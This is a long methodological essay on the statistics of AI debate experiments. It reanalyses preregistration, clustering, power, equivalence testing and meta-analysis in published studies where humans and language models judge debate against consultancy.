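In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated four such freedoms in experiments with no true effect and 20 observations per condition. Adding ten observations per condition when the first test was not significant raised the false positive rate to 7.7%. Choosing among two related outcomes and their average raised it to 9.5%, optionally controlling for gender to 11.7%, and optionally dropping one of three conditions to 12.6%. Combining all four raised it to 60.7%.

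They also ran a real experiment, which seemed to show that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The first write-up was truthful but left out a third song, most of the questions they had asked, and the fact that they checked the results after roughly every ten participants. The reported analysis also adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

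### One reported test can hide several

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that the problem arises whenever the choice of test depends on the data, even if nobody tries several tests and picks the best.

Suppose debate and consultancy are equally good, and a team runs the same study 1,000 times. Half of its judges are experienced and half are novices, and the two groups provide equally precise data. The team's hypothesis is only that the protocol matters.

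- In about 50 studies, the overall gap is significant, and the team reports it.
- In about 65 more, the overall gap is not significant but the gap in one of the halves is. The team reports that half, and it has an explanation ready: experienced judges know how to use a debate, or novices have the most to gain from one.

The false positive rate is therefore about 11.5%, although each article contains one significant test of one hypothesis. Even if the team runs only one test, choosing the half with the larger gap in the raw percentages gives a rate of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, because the larger gap also has the smaller p-value.

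Gelman and Loken doubt that researchers would have made the same choices with other data, even when they accurately say, as they often do, that they analysed their data in only one way. Gelman and Loken compare two 2013 articles in the same psychology journal on how women's behaviour varies over the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6–14 with all other days and the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, but either team could have defended the other's choice.

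A better reply is that an article should report what the researchers found, even if different data would have led them to write a different article. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for this. But a p-value is valid only for a fixed procedure, so it loses its usual meaning once the choice of test depends on the data.

### What to fix in advance for a clustered study

A registration for a debate study needs some items that a standard form for psychology experiments may not include. The examples in the table use a design from the power calculations that had about 85% power to detect a 10-point gap.

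| Item | Example of a sufficiently specific entry |
|---|---|
| Primary contrast | Final accuracy under debate minus final accuracy under consultancy, in percentage points, with a two-sided test at 0.05 |
| Population of inference | New judges from the same platform and new questions of the same type |
| Random effects | Intercepts and protocol slopes for judges and for questions |
| Fallback if the model does not converge | Remove the correlations, then the intercepts, and keep the slopes. If that fails, fit a Bayesian model with the priors listed |
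| Sample sizes | 40 judges and 96 questions, with 24 verdicts per judge |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 960 verdicts or on a stated date, with no tests before then |
| Exclusions | Judges who fail the comprehension check, and questions whose answer two independent readers reject before any judging |
| Scoring | A final probability of exactly 50% counts as half right |
| Pilots | No pilot verdict enters the analysis |
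| Family of tests | The primary contrast alone. Three named subgroup tests form a second family with Holm's correction |

The population a study generalizes to determines which random effects the model needs. If the team chooses that population after seeing the p-values for both the broad and the narrow claim, it can report whichever claim is significant.

The registration must state the number of clusters as well as the number of verdicts. Simmons and colleagues ask for at least 20 observations per condition, which is a sensible minimum for experiments with one observation per person. In a debate study, a single judge could supply all 20. Simmons and colleagues also warn that Bayesian methods add choices, such as the prior. A Bayesian fallback therefore helps only if its priors are registered.

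### The 2025 confirmation-bias study

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, registered two experiments on people who check a language model's answers. The model chose its own answer, unlike an ordinary consultant, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The model answered 75% of them correctly in both experiments.

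#### The first experiment

The 192 participants came from the online platform Prolific, and each answered four questions from a pool of 192. They gave a probability for each answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final probability. Half first read arguments the model had written for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate. Separately, half knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI system became more accurate by imitating their questioning.

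Recchia and colleagues registered eight hypotheses. They expected people working with the model to be more accurate than the model alone, but people were less accurate (71% against 75%, p = 0.007). They also expected accuracy to improve more among people who read both arguments, but found no significant difference (p = 0.43).

Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. Accuracy was significantly below the model's 75% without the arguments (p = 0.003) but not with them (p = 0.37). This does not show that the arguments helped, because the 4-point difference between the groups was not itself significant (p of about 0.2, calculated from the published intervals). The comparison would have had 80% power only if the true difference were about 8 points or more.

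The registered analysis was a mixed-effects model with random intercepts for participants and questions, plus controls for numeracy, a reasoning test, topic and knowledge of the bonus. Both versions with accuracy as the outcome failed to converge. Recchia and colleagues then added simpler models without random effects or most of the controls, so the 0.43 comes from a model that treats a person's answers as independent. This probably matters little here, because with four questions per person an intraclass correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of only 1.3, and ignoring the link between first and final answers usually makes a test of change too cautious.

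The departures from the plan were fairly minor. The registered formula nested participants within protocols, although protocol was already a fixed effect, and the researchers replaced the nesting with separate intercepts. They had also hoped to recruit people who had taken an earlier reasoning test and had no experience of law, medicine or Lojban. After a 20-person pilot, too few of them were taking part, so the researchers opened the study to other British users of the platform and excluded the pilot participants.

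One exploratory result about debate is that, when the model's own answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not (p < 0.001). Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern with language models as judges, so this is a good hypothesis to test in a registered study.

#### The second experiment

The second experiment was much larger per person. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who each answered the same 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. One group also received questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to check its answer. At $17.50 per question, the basic fees alone come to about $89,000 for 5,088 verdicts.

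The three registered hypotheses were that these guidelines would improve accuracy, the final log-odds given to the right answer, and the change in those log-odds. The primary analysis reduced each participant's data to a single score and compared the groups with a *t*-test, which is a simple way to account for clustering by judge.

| Outcome | Guidelines | Control | p, all participants | p, first wave | p, second wave |
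|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 74% | 0.19 | 0.027 | 0.54 |
| Final log-odds of the right answer | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.13 | 0.029 | 0.83 |
| Change in log-odds | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0.87 |

None of the registered tests was significant, but the null result for accuracy is informative. The study had 90% power to detect an improvement of four questions out of 48, or about 8 percentage points. The published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +1 percentage points for the effect of the guidelines, which excludes an improvement that large.

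That interval applies to new participants on the same 48 questions. Scores in the control group had a standard deviation of only 4 points, but it would have been about 6 by chance if the answers were independent and equally likely to be right. This suggests that participants mostly got the same questions right and wrong, as we would expect if they usually accepted the model's answer. A new set of questions could therefore change the results more than a new set of people.

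The table also shows how tempting an unregistered subgroup analysis can be. The 67 people in the first wave did significantly worse with the guidelines on all three outcomes, and the 39 in the second wave did not. Recchia and colleagues improved the instructions between the waves and added a $15 bonus for each right answer, changes that could be used to explain the different results. They labelled the separate analyses exploratory and noted that the second wave had less power. For the change in log-odds, the difference between the two waves has a p-value of about 0.15 (calculated from the published means and standard deviations, assuming equal groups).

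The registered secondary analysis gave a different result from the primary one. In a mixed-effects model with random intercepts for participants, topics and questions, people with the guidelines improved less (p = 0.010). A *t*-test on the same outcome gave p = 0.09. The estimates are almost identical, at −0.16 and −0.17, but the standard error is 0.060 in the model and about 0.094 in the *t*-test.

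The model has a smaller standard error because it has no random slope for the change over time. It therefore assumes that everyone in a group has the same true improvement, but people differed in how much they changed. If the *t*-test's standard error is right, a test using the model's standard error of 0.060 would give a false positive about 21% of the time. The *t*-test deserves more weight here, and because Recchia and colleagues had registered it as primary, they could not make the model's smaller p-value the main result afterwards.

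Their appendix lists the other departures. Three fewer people than planned completed the first wave, so the second wave had three more. The new bonus was an explicit departure from the registration. They also added an unregistered group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing the model's answers. This group was right 73% of the time, similar to the other two groups, but with ten people the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 82%.

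The finding in the title is exploratory too. Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened in both groups and both waves, but always on the same 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. The result is good evidence that research can strengthen a mistaken belief on hard questions like these, but weaker evidence about how often it does so elsewhere.

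The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), describes the first experiment as preliminary work and the second as the main study. If the article had left out the first experiment, readers would not have known that a form of debate had also failed to produce an overall benefit.

### Does registration leave enough freedom?

Researchers who are still designing a protocol need to change it often. They may discover that debaters run out of space or that judges misunderstand the scoring, and a plan written before the first session would prevent them from fixing these problems. Khan and colleagues used most of their verdicts to train judges and adjust the set-up.

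The best approach is to separate exploratory rounds from a confirmatory one. In the exploratory rounds, researchers may change anything and report the results as exploratory. They then freeze the protocol, register the analysis, and run the confirmatory round with new judges and new questions. Simmons and colleagues similarly ask researchers either to label exploratory work clearly or to follow it with an exact replication of the design and analysis that worked. Khan and colleagues did part of this by setting questions aside for the final test, although their judges had practised in earlier rounds.

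This separation is difficult when judges and questions are scarce, because each question that researchers use for exploration leaves one fewer for the final test and so lowers its power. Researchers should therefore plan the size of the confirmatory round before they use most of their questions in pilots.

A registration can also be stricter than necessary. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* tested a claim about precognition and ruled out exploratory analyses in advance. The researchers broke this rule after realizing that other scientists would probably explore the public data, but they still based their conclusions only on the registered analysis. A better plan would have allowed exploration under a separate label. According to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, researchers can register their data processing even when a study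 tests no hypothesis.

### When the registered model is wrong

A more serious objection is that registration can commit researchers to a poor analysis. The secondary model in the confirmation-bias study, for example, is missing a random slope, and registering the model does not correct that.

Researchers can catch many such mistakes before registering. A power simulation with no true effect would have revealed this one if the simulated participants had differed in how much they improved. Recchia and colleagues did run a power simulation, but for the *t*-test.

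If a mistake comes to light later, researchers should correct it and say so. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a protocol for a study of attitudes to AI in surgery, commits the researchers to a table that lists each registered decision, the change, the reason for it, and the result of the original analysis. This format is useful because it lets readers see whether the correction made the result significant.

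Registered reports go further than preregistration, because a journal sends the plan to reviewers before data collection and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. A statistician can then object to the statistical model while there is still time to change it, and null results get published. However, the review takes months, and the language model that argues in the debates may be out of date by the time the study begins.

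For studies without a registration, the most useful check is to repeat the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. Simmons and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether results depend on arbitrary decisions, such as whether to subtract a baseline measure or include it as a predictor. That choice also mattered in Carro and colleagues' comparison of debate with consultancy. The share of analyses that reach significance is not a test, because the analyses all use the same verdicts. Adding poor analyses can also make a result look robust. If half of the 64 combinations leave out necessary slopes, their p-values will tend to be too small.

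Releasing the data for each verdict lets others make these checks. Simmons and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since few readers will download the data, and a team that omits a condition from its article can also omit it from the file. Both points are fair, but one specialist's reanalysis can still help everyone else. For a debate study, the file should have one row per verdict, with codes for the judge, question, story, transcript and debaters, plus the protocol, the date and the judge's probabilities. Recchia and colleagues released their data and code with the conference version, so others should be able to refit their model with the missing slope.

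### How closely articles follow their registrations

Evidence from other fields suggests that undisclosed departures from preregistered plans are common. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a review of sports science, found that more than two thirds of registered articles reported hypotheses that were not in the registration. It also cites an analysis of 459 registered psychology studies, of which 52% left out a registered hypothesis and 57% added a new one.

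*A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that 28% of articles followed their preregistered plan or disclosed every departure from it. That 28% was four articles, which implies a sample of only about 14 and a 95% interval from 8% to 58%. In an earlier sample from *Psychological Science*, 18% of articles did so.

Some of these departures may have improved the research. The autism review stresses that changing a plan is often desirable if the researchers disclose the change. A vague plan can make an article seem to follow its plan more closely than it does. If researchers register only that they will "compare accuracy using a mixed-effects model", almost any choice of random effects fits the plan.

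Reviewers rarely check a study's registration. In a study of 201 registered articles in the PLOS journals, cited in the sports science review, 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration, and 10% discussed how it related to the article. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years.

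Cummins and colleagues think this is mainly because the comparison is slow and tedious, and they built a tool that does part of it with language models. Users choose which items to compare, so a reviewer of a debate study could add random effects or the number of questions. For each item, the tool finds the relevant passages in both documents, gives a verdict and quotes the supporting text. Cummins and colleagues are still measuring the tool's accuracy and advise users to verify everything it reports.

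## How much of the published human evidence could be chance

Readers can check whether chance could explain a published accuracy gap even when a study was not registered, because most debate studies with human judges report enough numbers to recalculate the uncertainty. If a number is missing, a stated assumption can usually replace it. In two studies, debate's lead over consultancy is unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for clustering. The other comparisons with consultancy, and most of the null results, are consistent with debate having no effect or helping a good deal.

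### The short debates of 2022

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debate with one argument per side and no replies. Fourteen hired writers read stories from QuALITY and argued for assigned answers, supporting each argument with up to three quotations. The judges, 194 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds per question and could search the full story. They worked under three conditions: the story alone, the story with quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments.

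Three workers judged each question under each condition. The released data cover 1,472 questions, which implies 4,416 verdicts per condition, or about 23 per judge. The article reports accuracy separately for three groups of questions, defined by how the researchers picked the wrong answer. About half of the questions are in one group. If the rest are split evenly between the other two, overall accuracy was 67% with the story alone, 73% with quotations, and 71% with quotations and arguments.

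Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect, but they published no test comparing arguments with quotations alone. On the recovered figures, judges did about 2.7 points worse with the arguments, with a standard error of 1.0 point if verdicts are independent. Judges who did well under one condition tended to do well under the others (correlations of 0.15 to 0.43). Clustering probably matters little here, though, because judges rotated through all three conditions and every question appeared under all three, so differences in skill and difficulty largely cancel out. The arguments may have done slight harm, and they almost certainly did not help much.

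This depends on counting the quotations as part of the baseline. In most later experiments, judges could not see the story, and quotations were among the main things a debate gave them. Judges with quotations and arguments did about 3.4 points better than judges who had only the story.

The two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments and used 16 judges. All of them saw quotations and could read the story for up to five minutes per answer. Judges could abstain, which was worthwhile below 60% certainty under the first payment scheme and below 75% under the second. Under the first scheme, accuracy was 74.8% without arguments and 72.2% with them. If we leave out abstentions, these figures rise to 81% and 78%, and accuracy under the second scheme is 83% with or without arguments.

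The researchers used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares effects with the variation between judges. This method accounts for clustering by judge but not by question. They found no significant effect of arguments on accuracy. The degrees of freedom in the related analysis of confidence imply that it covered 13 judges.

The article doesn't report the number of verdicts, but its percentages imply a minimum. Some percentages for the first and second answers differ by only 0.3 points, so even allowing for rounding, one verdict changed a percentage by less than 0.4 points. Each condition therefore had more than 250 verdicts, or at least 16 per judge. The true number may be much higher, because the bonus calculations assume 200 responses per judge.

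### Hidden stories and language-model debaters

Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judges and used GPT-4-Turbo to argue. Their final test had four protocols, a static version (a finished transcript) and an interactive version of both debate and consultancy. A balanced rotation assigned questions to protocols, so each of the 21 judges gave about 11 verdicts per protocol. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy (88% against 78%), with a p-value of 0.001 for the static versions and 0.048 for the interactive ones.

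If those p-values come from tests that treat verdicts as independent, a design effect of 1.5 would raise them to 0.007 and 0.11, and a design effect of 2 would raise them to 0.02 and 0.16. The interactive result on its own is therefore fragile. The combined 10-point lead across both versions has a standard error of about 2.4 points and would remain significant unless the design effect exceeded 4.5.

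The design limits clustering because every judge served under every protocol and the researchers generated a new transcript for each session. Judges who had the same question therefore did not share an advocate's lucky or unlucky choice of quotations. The main remaining concern is clustering by question, across the 47 questions. If the gap varies by 17 points between questions, as assumed in the earlier worked example, the standard error would be 4.1 points and the 95% interval would run from about 2 to 18 points.

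The pilot rounds are some evidence that the result did not depend on the choice of questions. Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments before the final test, and six of them included both protocols, with 2,026 verdicts on 128 other questions. Debate beat consultancy in all six and again in the final test. If the protocols were equally good, seven independent gaps would all have the same sign with probability 2/2⁷, or about 0.016. However, the same judges took part throughout, so the gaps were not fully independent. Also, in the four earliest of these six pilots, consultants did not yet have twice a debater's word limit, so debate may have benefited from longer transcripts.

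The no-help baseline rests on 480 verdicts. Debate's 28-point lead over it has a standard error of 2.7 points if verdicts are independent, but the two groups of verdicts concern different questions. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, this would add about 5 points of uncertainty, and the 95% interval would still run from about 17 to 39 points. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the gap. The result is also unsurprising, because any quotation helps a judge who has not read the story, and even consultancy beat no help by 18 points.

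### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges from a pool of 650, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. GPT-4o argued about 121 factual claims, and judges questioned it over three rounds. Only language models judged the study's additional claims about climate change, so the human evidence covers only COVID-19.

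The analysis covers 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Judges completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies, which implies about 51 debate judges and 68 consultancy judges. Some people therefore judged only consultancies, so differences in skill between judges cancel only partly when the two formats are compared. Final accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy (p < 0.01). Initial accuracy was 63.2% for debate and 61.4% for consultancy, which explains little of the final gap.

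Rahman and colleagues also fitted mixed-effects models with a random intercept for each judge but no term for the claim. One of these directly tests whether debate's lead differs between the two belief groups. The interaction odds ratio is 1.55 (95% interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13), so the larger lead among mainstream judges could well be due to chance. The separate models for debate and consultancy control for different variables (residence in one, political stance in the other), partly because the researchers used stepwise selection.

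We can also use the published intervals from the separate models to estimate how alike one judge's verdicts were. Comparing them with the intervals we would expect from independent sessions gives a design effect of about 1.2 for debate and 1.6 for consultancy, or intraclass correlations of about 0.02 and 0.11. The second correlation is probably too high because political stance overlaps with beliefs about COVID-19. The New York University model implied similar values, 0.025 and 0.09. Khan and colleagues also found that judges differed more under consultancy, mainly because some were much better than others at resisting a wrong consultant. Across these three quite different studies, clustering by judge seems to be mild under debate and stronger under consultancy.

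### The human studies side by side

The table lists the accuracy gaps from all the human studies discussed so far that compared debate with another procedure or with judges' own first answers. It leaves out the detective-story study, which only compared debates with one another. A positive gap favors debate. The standard errors are in percentage points and were calculated from published or recovered figures.

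| Study | Baseline | Verdicts (debate, baseline) | Gap | Standard error, independent | Design effect 1.5 | Design effect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Consultancy | 477, 477 | 10 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 448, 448 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | Consultancy | 154, 96 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 324, 80 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
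| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as advocate | Consultancy | 87, 76 | −2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Code-debate pilots | Consultancy | 20, 20 | −15 | 10.2 | 12.5 | 14.4 |
| Khan and colleagues | No help | 477, 480 | 28 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Story alone | 4,416, 4,416 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Story and quotations | 4,416, 4,416 | −2.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
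| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Story and quotations | 250, 250 | −2.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Own first answer | 448 pairs | 6.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Carro and colleagues | Own first answer | 324 pairs | 10.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Talking to the model without reading both arguments | 384, 384 | 4 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

The table rests on these assumptions:

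- Khan and colleagues' 953 verdicts divide equally between debate and consultancy. The published error rates fit a split of about 487 to 466.
- The single-turn accuracies use the even split described above, and the number of verdicts comes from the released data.
- The two-turn study has the minimum of 250 verdicts per condition, so its standard errors are upper limits. They would be about 45% smaller with 800 verdicts.
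- For Carro and colleagues, the table combines the three groups that read a debate on the same question, before any discussion.
- For Rahman and colleagues' comparison with first answers, the published percentages imply 74 changes to the right answer and 43 away from it.
- The design effects of 1.5 and 2 are illustrative. They are probably too high for the single-turn study, and they may be too low for Khan and colleagues if debate helps on some questions far more than on others.

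Among the comparisons with consultancy, only the gaps in Khan and colleagues and in Rahman and colleagues stay at least 1.96 standard errors from zero under a design effect of 2. The Rahman gap would lose significance at a design effect of about 2.6. That study used 121 claims, so variation between questions matters less. If its claims varied as much as the questions in the worked example, the gap's standard error would be about 3.6 points.

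Judges who see a debate are far more accurate than judges with no help when the source is hidden, slightly more accurate when it can be searched, and equally accurate or slightly less so when the relevant quotations are also provided. In both studies that recorded judges' first answers, accuracy rose after debate, and the gains remain distinguishable from zero under a design effect of 2. A second look at the question probably does not explain the gain in Rahman and colleagues' study on its own, because accuracy there fell by about 1 point after consultancy.

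### What the null results still allow

To interpret a non-significant gap, we need to know which gap sizes its confidence interval includes. The next table gives 95% intervals for the comparisons in which debate showed no significant benefit.

| Comparison | Independent verdicts | Design effect 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, against story and quotations | −4.5 to −0.8 | −5.3 to 0.0 |
| Two-turn, at least 250 verdicts per condition | −10 to 5 | −14 to 8 |
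| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | −2 to 10 | −5 to 13 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as advocate | −15 to 10 | −20 to 16 |
| Code-debate pilots | −35 to 5 | −43 to 13 |

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the interval for debate's effect still included a 10-point advantage, as large as the one found with human debaters. Kenton and colleagues' summary that debate was ineffective with GPT-4 therefore needs particular caution. The results for human and GPT-4 debaters differ by about 12.5 points, with a standard error of 8.3 (p ≈ 0.13), so the data do not show that the type of debater mattered.

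To run an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, such as 5 points, below which they would not care about the difference. They then run two one-sided tests:

1. Can they reject the possibility that debate is at least 5 points better?
2. Can they reject the possibility that debate is at least 5 points worse?

If both tests are significant at 0.05, the protocols are equivalent within that margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, lies entirely between −5 and 5.

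With this margin, only the single-turn study demonstrates equivalence. Its 90% interval runs from −4.2 to −1.1 points, or from −4.9 to −0.4 with a design effect of 2, so a gap can be significantly different from zero and still be too small to matter. The two-turn study fails at the minimum number of verdicts because its 90% interval reaches −9 points. Someone deciding whether to pay for debates might care only about the first of the two tests, since they would decline whether the protocol was harmful or useless. If verdicts are independent, the two-turn study passes that test with an upper limit of 3.9 points, but it fails with a design effect of 2.

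Researchers must choose the equivalence margin before seeing the data, or they could pick a margin that the interval happens to satisfy. Showing equivalence also takes a large study. If two protocols both had a true accuracy of 74%, showing with 80% power that they are equivalent within 5 points would take about 1,320 independent verdicts per protocol. Among the human studies, only the single-turn experiment was that large, which was possible because each verdict took about a minute and cost at most 55 cents.

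### Whether the gaps can be combined

A meta-analysis averages estimates, weighting each by 1/SE² so that more precise studies count for more. Debate's average lead over consultancy across the six comparisons is 8.6 points, with a standard error of 1.7 points if verdicts are independent and 2.3 points with a design effect of 2. Without the study by Khan and colleagues, which has almost half of the weight, the average lead is 7.4 points, with a standard error of 3.2 points at the same design effect of 2. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the consultancy results as a whole.

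It is less clear what the 8.6 points measure. The advocates were students, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude models and a specially tuned mix of arguments chosen for persuasiveness, and the tasks ranged from fiction to computer code. The calculation behind the 8.6 points assumes that the true gap is the same in all of these cases. A random-effects calculation lets the true gap differ between studies, and estimates its standard deviation at about 4 points. The average then falls to 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 12. The prediction interval for the true gap in a new study, with its own task and debaters, runs from about −6 to 20 points.

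Most people want to know whether debate would help in their own setting, and the last interval, which covers that case, includes zero. With only six studies, the estimate of 4 points is itself very uncertain. Pooling the studies is a valid way to test whether debate ever beats consultancy, but it does not give a general estimate of debate's effect.

Four of the gaps lie between 9.9 and 10.5 points, but their closeness is mostly luck. Their standard errors are 2.4 to 6.2 points, so sampling error alone should have spread them out by several points even if the true gap were the same everywhere. The evidence is therefore less consistent than it looks, and the two smallest comparisons show gaps in the opposite direction.

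Pooling the comparisons that used a no-help baseline would be a mistake. Khan and colleagues' gap of 28 points and the single-turn gap of −2.7 points are more than ten standard errors apart, because the first baseline withheld the story and the second supplied the story and the best quotations. An average of the two gaps would describe neither situation. Combining either gap with the consultancy comparisons would be even worse, since a consultant can mislead a judge who would have done better alone.

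### What selective publication could have done

Selective publication could have inflated the combined lead over consultancy. Suppose each unpublished study was as precise as the New York University comparison and found an average gap of zero. With a design effect of 2, it would take about 27 such studies to make the lead non-significant and about ten to halve it to 4.3 points.

Twenty-seven such studies is implausible in a field where one can take a year. Ten is also a lot, although fewer would be enough if their results had gone against debate. This kind of calculation assumes that the published results are unbiased, so it does not account for flexible analysis within a study.

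Selective publication also tends to leave the smallest published studies with the largest leads. That pattern is absent here, since the code-debate pilots and the GPT-4 comparison have the lowest gaps in the table. Six comparisons are too few for a formal test, but researchers in this field have clearly been willing to publish disappointing results, and the titles of both 2022 articles state such results.

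Selection among set-ups is harder to rule out. Improving a protocol in pilots does not bias a final test on new questions, but the published gaps then describe protocols after tuning. Khan and colleagues tuned both sides, selecting the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments for both consultants and debaters, and reported all of their pilot rounds. Other studies give less information about versions the researchers abandoned.

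### Thousands of verdicts from language models

Language models can judge thousands of debates overnight, so a common reply is that human samples need not limit this research. When Kenton and colleagues used four models as judges in 2024, debate beat consultancy on all nine of their tasks. Debate also beat having the judge answer directly when the judge could not see the source text, but it had little or no advantage over direct answers on most other tasks. Kenton and colleagues described the models as stand-ins for human judges and suggested human studies as a comparison, partly because they suspected that training had prepared the models to answer questions but not to judge debates.

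In the variance formula for a crossed design, more questions reduce the question term and more verdicts reduce the residual term. But a single model is a single judge, so *J* is 1 and the judge term stays at τ²_J. Asking the model again at a temperature of zero, which makes its output nearly deterministic, mostly returns the same verdict. At higher temperatures the answers vary, but averaging them only measures that one model more precisely and doesn't add judges.

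*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 experiment, shows how large the judge term can be. It used 976 coding problems and 120 logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The outcome was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

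| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's lead in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |

The three large leads are significant at p < 0.01 when the analysis resamples problems and holds the models fixed. For a claim about new pairs of models, however, the sample is only five pairs. Their average lead is 9.0 points, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points between pairs. A *t*-test on the five values gives a 95% interval from −0.6 to 18.5 points and a p-value of about 0.06. Adding more problems would hardly narrow that interval. Matching the 2.4-point standard error of Khan and colleagues' human comparison would take about ten pairs, and they would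 have to be more independent than these five, two of which include Qwen3.5-35B.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* acknowledges the small number of pairs. To explain the split, it proposes that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. This is plausible and testable on new pairs. If it is right, a model's result depends on specific abilities that a human judge may not share.

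The objection about sample size does not apply if the model in the experiment is the judge that developers intend to use, as in much automated training, where one model grades another. Thousands of verdicts from that model are then the right evidence until its developer replaces it. They are weak evidence about the human judges in the original proposal.

### How human and model judges have differed

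In the study by Carro and colleagues, people and models judged debates from the same dataset, so their results can be compared directly. People's accuracy rose by about 10 points after debate. Eight models made more than 75,000 decisions. Among the five proprietary models, the change in accuracy averaged almost exactly zero, ranging from a fall of 6.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to a rise of 5.6 points for GPT-5.2. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

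Part of this difference comes from initial accuracy. The proprietary models were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, which left little room to improve, while the people began near 50%. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs, the models' initial accuracy fell to about 50%, but their average gain was 3.5 points, still well below the human figure. Instructed beliefs also seem to work differently from real ones. GPT-5.2 with a false belief fell from 17% to 6% accuracy after debate, while people who began with a false belief more often moved towards the truth.

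Model judges can also exaggerate debate's advantage. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debate led consultancy by 22 points with model judges (76% against 54%) and by 10 points with people. In Carro and colleagues' study, the gain was much smaller with model judges than with people. Since the errors go in both directions, no fixed correction would reliably predict human results from model results.

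Even equal averages can be misleading. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates and people in 70.1%. However, the model and the people were often wrong about different claims. They gave the same verdict in 67.9% of the debates they both judged, while two unrelated judges with these accuracies would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302).

Giving the model a persona based on each participant's age, education, politics and beliefs did not make it a better substitute for the participant in debates. With the persona, agreement was 66.1%, slightly lower than without it, while accuracy rose to between 77% and 79%, well above the participants' own. Running one model with 68 personas is therefore not equivalent to sampling 68 people, because it only varies the model's instructions.

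Model judges are still useful for planning, because they can cheaply identify questions that are too easy and give a first estimate of how much the gap varies between questions. They agree only modestly with people on individual claims, so it seems best to use that estimate as one of several values in a power simulation.
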